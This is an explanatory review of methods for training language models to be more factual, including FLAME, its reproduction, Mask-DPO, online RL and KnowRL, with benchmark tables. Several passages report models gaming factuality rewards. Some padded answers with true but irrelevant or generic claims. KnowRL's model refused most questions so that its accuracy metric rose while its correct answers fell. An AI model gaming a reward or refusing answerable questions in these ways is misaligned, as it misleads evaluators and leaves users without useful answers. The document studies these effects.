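The FLAME paper acknowledges that nobody has carefully checked whether FActScore is valid outside biographies, which affects two of its three factual tests. It also leaves open whether accuracy and helpfulness would conflict in large-scale alignment, and whether models might learn to exploit the factuality reward.

### The independent reproduction

Amatya and colleagues rebuilt the training data from the published description and retrained four versions of Llama-2 70B, using about 547 GPU hours. They had to make three substitutions:

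- Lin and colleagues had not released their reward models. The reproduction used its own SFT model to grade instruction following and a recovered copy of the Llama-based checker for facts.
- To score Alpaca Fact and FAVA, it used an openly available retrieval model to find the evidence.
- OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 version that judged the original Alpaca Eval comparisons, so a later GPT-4 Turbo took its place.

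The results below have the published figures in brackets.

| Model | Biography | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 53.9 (44.7) | 44.3 (38.6) | 54.7 (54.4) | 26.1% (27.1%) |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 54.6 (49.5) | 45.5 (41.4) | 54.2 (54.2) | 19.3% (29.1%) |
| Standard alignment | 51.6 (42.3) | 43.7 (41.6) | 51.5 (52.9) | 50.0% (50.0%) |
| FLAME | 54.2 (47.9) | 46.2 (48.7) | 50.9 (58.9) | 37.7% (51.2%) |

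FLAME again beat standard alignment on biographies, but by 2.6 points instead of 5.6. The gain on Alpaca Fact was 2.5 points instead of 7.1, and there was none on FAVA. FLAME's win rate of 37.7% is about seven standard errors below 50%, so the judge clearly preferred the answers from standard alignment.

In the reproduction, standard DPO lowered the biography score by 2.3 points, close to the published 2.4. The benefit of training on self-written responses mostly did not reproduce. Factuality-aware SFT beat standard SFT by only 0.7 points on biographies, compared with 4.8 in the original. Most of the reproduced gain on biographies came from the preference stage, where FLAME lost less accuracy than standard alignment did.

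FLAME's reproduced biography score of 54.2 is higher than the published 47.9, but its advantage is smaller because the comparison model's score rose more, from 42.3 to 51.6. Amatya and colleagues don't explain why both scores rose, but FActScore depends heavily on the models that do the checking. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, scored biographies by ten models with an evaluator built from open models. They compared the results with scores from two other evaluators that Min and colleagues had published for the same models. GPT-4 scored 73.1 and 59.9 with the earlier evaluators and 50.1 with the new one. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, but the gaps between them did. ChatGPT led InstructGPT by about 19 points with both earlier evaluators and by 10.6 with the new one.

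A more lenient evaluator could explain the higher scores. The evaluator Lin and colleagues used counts a fact as supported only if two separate checks agree, so dropping either check would raise scores. Shorter biographies could also raise them, but Amatya and colleagues give no fact counts for their 70B models.

### What could explain the gap?

A bias towards long answers does not explain the low win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a bias can be large. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers and 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. The paper corrects for this by fitting a statistical model of the judge's choices and using it to estimate the win rate if both answers were equally long. This correction raised the reproduced FLAME's win rate only from 37.7% to 38.6%.

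The new judge could matter more. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that replacing a judge model can change the ranking of results as well as their scores. But the size of the effect varies. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive releases of one judge model family differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. In the FLAME reproduction, the new judge gave standard SFT a win rate of 26.1% against standard alignment, close to the original 27.1%. A judge that scored answers very differently would probably have changed that figure too, though the new judge might still have penalized something specific to the self-written style.

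Part of the loss of helpfulness appeared before the substituted reward models were used, so they cannot explain all of it. After SFT alone, the factuality-aware model's win rate was 6.8 points below standard SFT, whereas in the original it was 2.0 points above. This suggests that the cause was the judge or the SFT data, which Amatya and colleagues had to regenerate. Their classifier may also have sorted the training instructions differently, since it classified 253 Alpaca Eval instructions as fact-based, compared with 241 in the original.

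They also left out the grading examples that FLAME includes in its factuality-aware SFT data. If the model graded its own responses, as FLAME requires, its grades were probably less reliable and its instruction-following pairs worse. This could have widened the helpfulness gap during the preference stage, which would be a fault of the reproduction rather than of FLAME.

On FAVA, both SFT models scored within 0.3 points of their published figures, so the new scoring seems to give similar results for similar models. This makes the different evidence search a less likely explanation for the discrepancy. The difference emerged in the preference stage, where FLAME lost 3.3 points instead of gaining 4.7. Weaker factuality rankings could have caused this, even though the substitute checker follows the published design. So could a training detail that the paper omits and the missing code would have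 shown.

Chance may account for some of the difference in the biography gains. Amatya and colleagues trained each version once, and neither team reports how much the scores vary between people or training runs. If the difference between two models' scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across people, the average difference over 183 people would have a standard error of about 1.5 points. A gain of 2.6 points would then be weak evidence of improvement on its own, and chance could plausibly explain the gap between 2.6 and 5.6.

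Amatya and colleagues say they cannot isolate the cause of the lower win rate. They wrote to Lin and colleagues about the discrepancies but had no reply when they finished their paper. Scoring the original models' answers with the new judge would show how much of the gap comes from the judge alone, but Lin and colleagues released neither the models nor a full set of their answers.

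## How does FLAME compare with other ways of training for factuality?

Before FLAME, *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, which also ranks a model's own answers by accuracy and trains the model on the rankings. Later methods change the facts in the SFT responses, the parts of an answer that DPO rewards, or the way the model gets its training answers.

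### Ranking for accuracy alone

FactTune samples several answers to each prompt, scores each for accuracy and runs DPO on every pair with unequal scores. Tian and colleagues tried two kinds of score. One is FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, Llama-1 7B answers it 20 times, and the claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one.

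After SFT, 70.1% of the facts in Llama-2 7B's biographies were correct. FactTune raised this to 89.5% with FActScore rankings and to 84.6% with confidence rankings. With FActScore rankings, the average number of correct facts per biography also rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and the number of false ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Human raters confirmed a large gain for the Llama-1 version, from 58.2% to 84.6%.

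One run in FLAME's pilot study used nearly the same method as FactTune but gained less than 4 points. The choice of people may explain much of the difference. FactTune's subjects were all well known, while FLAME's ranged from famous to obscure, so Llama-2 probably knew less about FLAME's subjects.

FactTune's tests cover only biographies and medical questions, so they don't show whether the model still follows other instructions well. GPT-4 rated the trained Llama-1 model's answers as less conversational in 77.5% of 40 comparisons. The FactTune paper left open how to combine factuality rankings with the usual rewards for helpfulness. FLAME does this by adding instruction-following pairs.

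### Changing the facts in the SFT data

Becker and colleagues tested FLAME's first stage separately from its second. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on Open Assistant instructions with five kinds of responses:

- **Standard SFT** uses the human responses.
- **FLAME** uses the model's own responses where an instruction needs factual knowledge.
- **UNIT** removes claims from the human responses if the model gives them a low probability.
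- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the model's own responses and removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support.
- **Recall Rewrite** removes claims from the human responses if the model can't recall them when questioned.

Recall Rewrite can remove true statements. One human response said that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so the method deleted the claim. If too little of a response remains, the method replaces it with a refusal, as it did in 302 of 3,467 training examples.

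The table shows the results for biographies of 500 people:

| Training data | Refusals | Supported claims | Share supported when answering | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

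FLAME's SFT stage brought no improvement here. It also tied with standard SFT at 74.4 on WildHalu, a test covering 500 entities, about half of which have no Wikipedia page. In the 70B reproduction, this stage likewise brought almost no benefit. A 4B model's own answers probably contain more errors than a 70B model's, which could make them worse training material. Evidence Rewrite's higher score suggests that removing those errors helps.

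Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 is harder to interpret because this version of FActScore counts a refusal as fully correct. Excluding its 252 refusals, its biographies average about 52. If refusals counted as zero, Recall Rewrite would score about 26 and standard SFT about 33. Neither way of counting refusals is neutral, because many were useful but Recall Rewrite also gave only half as many supported claims. The refusals were mostly about people for whom the standard model made things up.

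The results depend heavily on the number of refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues limited these refusals to 100, the model refused to write 66 biographies and its FActScore was 49.7. The share of supported claims in its answers was 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's.

A further experiment gives better evidence for FLAME's premise that unfamiliar facts in SFT data do harm. Becker and colleagues kept the instructions, the 302 refusals and the number of other responses fixed, and varied the share of known claims among those that required knowledge:

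| Known claims in training | Refusals | Share supported when answering | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 69.9 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 38.7 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 38.4 |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits the earlier finding by Kang and colleagues that a model learns when to say "I don't know" if its training examples give that answer for what is unfamiliar to it. If the other training responses confidently state facts the model doesn't know, the refusals no longer separate the unfamiliar from the familiar.

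The harm doesn't grow steadily with the share of unknown claims, since the results for 50% and 0% are almost the same. The responses with only known claims were also longer, with 16.5 claims compared with 12.6 in those with only unknown claims. Still, the experiment supports FLAME's premise, even though FLAME's method of applying it failed on the same model.

### Changing what DPO rewards

In the invented coffee example, FLAME preferred a response with 17 true facts out of 20 to one with 18 out of 30. DPO then favours everything in the better response, including its three false facts, and works against the 18 true facts in the worse one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, remove these conflicting signals by labelling each sentence as true or false. They keep the DPO loss but replace the gain $g(y)$ of each response with a sum over selected sentences:

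$$g(y_w)=\sum_{i:\,s_i\text{ true}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}, \qquad g(y_l)=\sum_{j:\,s_j\text{ false}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

Here $s_i$ is a sentence and $s_{<i}$ is the text before it. The model learns only from true sentences in the better response and false ones in the worse response.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 others. A model called ANAH-v2 both labelled the training sentences and graded the test answers. They also graded most methods with FActScore.

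| Method | Correct sentences (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 49.2% | 19.4 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7 |
| FLAME, rebuilt by Gu and colleagues | 63.0% | – |
| Ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 labels | 68.4% | 23.4 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6 |

Mask-DPO scored 14.6 points higher than FLAME, but ordinary DPO with the same labels also beat FLAME, so masking accounts for only 9.1 of those points. Using the same model to label and grade probably also inflates the scores. Measured by FActScore, masking added 2.1 points.

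Mask-DPO raised the FActScore on biographies from 30.3 to 39.4. False facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Gu and colleagues did not measure win rates, so the effect on helpfulness is unknown.

Their experiments also help explain the steep drop in FLAME's pilot study. When the better answers came from the model with a reference document in its prompt and the worse ones from the model alone, DPO lowered accuracy to 39.4%, well below the untrained model's. The answers also became more than twice as long, similar to the growth in the number of facts in FLAME's pilot. But when both answers in each pair came from a different model, InternLM2-7B, accuracy rose to 59.4%. Unfamiliar text therefore did not lower accuracy when both answers had the same source. This supports the explanation that DPO learned the difference between the two sources,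 although InternLM2's answers may have contained fewer unfamiliar facts than the documents did.

F-DPO, by Chaduvula and colleagues, needs only a yes-or-no factuality label for each response. It swaps the two responses in a pair when the preferred one is false and the rejected one is factual, and it requires a larger gap in likelihood when only the preferred response is factual. On Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that an automatic judge gave a low factuality score fell from 42.4% to 8.4% with F-DPO and to 30.2% with ordinary DPO. On the smallest Gemma model, F-DPO raised that share slightly, from 9.8% without training to 11.6%. Chaduvula and colleagues did not run FLAME for comparison.

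### Training on fresh answers

Online reinforcement learning has the current model write new answers throughout training, instead of relying on fixed preference pairs as DPO does. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with FLAME, applies this method to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Such models often do worse on facts. On six tests of long answers, DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without this reasoning step.

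For each question, the model writes four answers, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. A program called VeriScore extracts the claims that can be checked and compares them with Google Search results. If it finds $T$ claims and supports $F$ of them, the reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{judged better than the reference answer}]$$

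The first term rewards precision, and the second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance and general quality by adding $\mu$ if a language model prefers the answer to one from a reference model. An answer in the wrong format gets a reward of −1.

The relevance term is there because a model can otherwise earn a high reward for true statements that don't answer the question. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It called him an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

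Their main model was trained with $\lambda$ set to zero, so it got no separate reward for detail. The first term still gives longer answers a higher score when precision is equal. If every claim is true, an answer with one claim scores 0.50 and an answer with twenty scores 0.95.

The table gives averages over the six tests for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with win rates against the untrained model:

| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
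|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then online training for precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then online training for precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

DPO and online training reached almost the same precision and differed mainly in helpfulness. Most of that difference comes from the relevance reward, which raised the win rate by 10.9 points. This DPO baseline ranked answers only by factual precision, apart from a limit on differences in length. FLAME also uses instruction-following pairs, so the comparison doesn't show that online training would beat FLAME.

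When Chen and colleagues added a small reward for detail but none for relevance, the model had the highest precision, 74.5%, and the lowest win rate, 36.9%. They found that it had filled its answers with true but general statements. They used different models to check facts in training and in testing, which makes it less likely that the gains come from the quirks of one model. They did not have people verify the results.

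### Avoiding errors by saying less

KnowRL, another reinforcement learning method, shows how a model can score better on accuracy yet be less useful. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering scores $3p-1$ points on average, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two thirds.

Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The number of correct answers fell from nine to two, and refusals rose from 10% to 93%. Accuracy still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, in line with the published gain, because the metric leaves out refusals.

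### Five methods on one model

Published results are hard to compare because each team uses different models, data and tests. Amatya and colleagues applied five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them the same way. The methods included FLAME, KnowRL and the online method of Chen and colleagues. The other two were FactAlign, which trains on labels for whole responses and single sentences, and FAITH, which adds an estimate of the model's knowledge to each prompt. The first two columns give the precision of long answers, measured by VeriScore.

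| Method | Biography | Alpaca Fact | SimpleQA correct | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 58.2% | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 34.2% | 62.4% | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 10.1% | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% |

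FLAME did not significantly improve on the untrained model in any of these tests. On SimpleQA, its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, but only because it declined to answer more often. It answered 32 of 1,000 questions correctly, compared with 34 before training. Its biographies also contained fewer supported claims (10.6, down from 12.0).

FAITH's high precision on biographies is misleading because its typical biography was about three words long. Apart from that, Amatya and colleagues found one significant gain over the untrained model. Chen and colleagues' method scored 0.017 higher on a combined measure of precision and recall for biographies, after irrelevant claims were removed.

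However, the comparison is a weak test of FLAME. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions, while FLAME is designed to start from a pre-trained model. Amatya and colleagues also reused the SFT data from their 70B reproduction, so the "self-written" responses came from Llama-2 70B. The 8B model was therefore trained on another model's facts, which FLAME's first stage is meant to avoid.

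They trained each method once, using small adapters (a limited set of added weights) instead of updating the whole model. They trained the method of Chen and colleagues for about a tenth of the published number of steps. After adjusting for length, FLAME's own factuality reward was higher for the untrained model's answers than for the trained model's, so FLAME's training may have been too weak to show what the method can do.

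The choice of metric often mattered more than the choice of method. About two fifths of the long responses contained true but irrelevant claims. One biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez said that the model had no information about him and then described garden designers in general. That biography scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward that Chen and colleagues used.

Excluding FAITH, whose answers were very short, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca Fact. It also put FLAME slightly ahead of the untrained model on both sets (29.4% against 28.3% on biographies and 50.0% against 49.1% on Alpaca Fact), though neither difference was significant. The filter probably removes too much, since two annotators who checked a sample agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove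 one.

The source of evidence had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that produce long answers. Wikipedia supported two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. FLAME moved from just below the untrained model to just above it, but the difference was again not significant.
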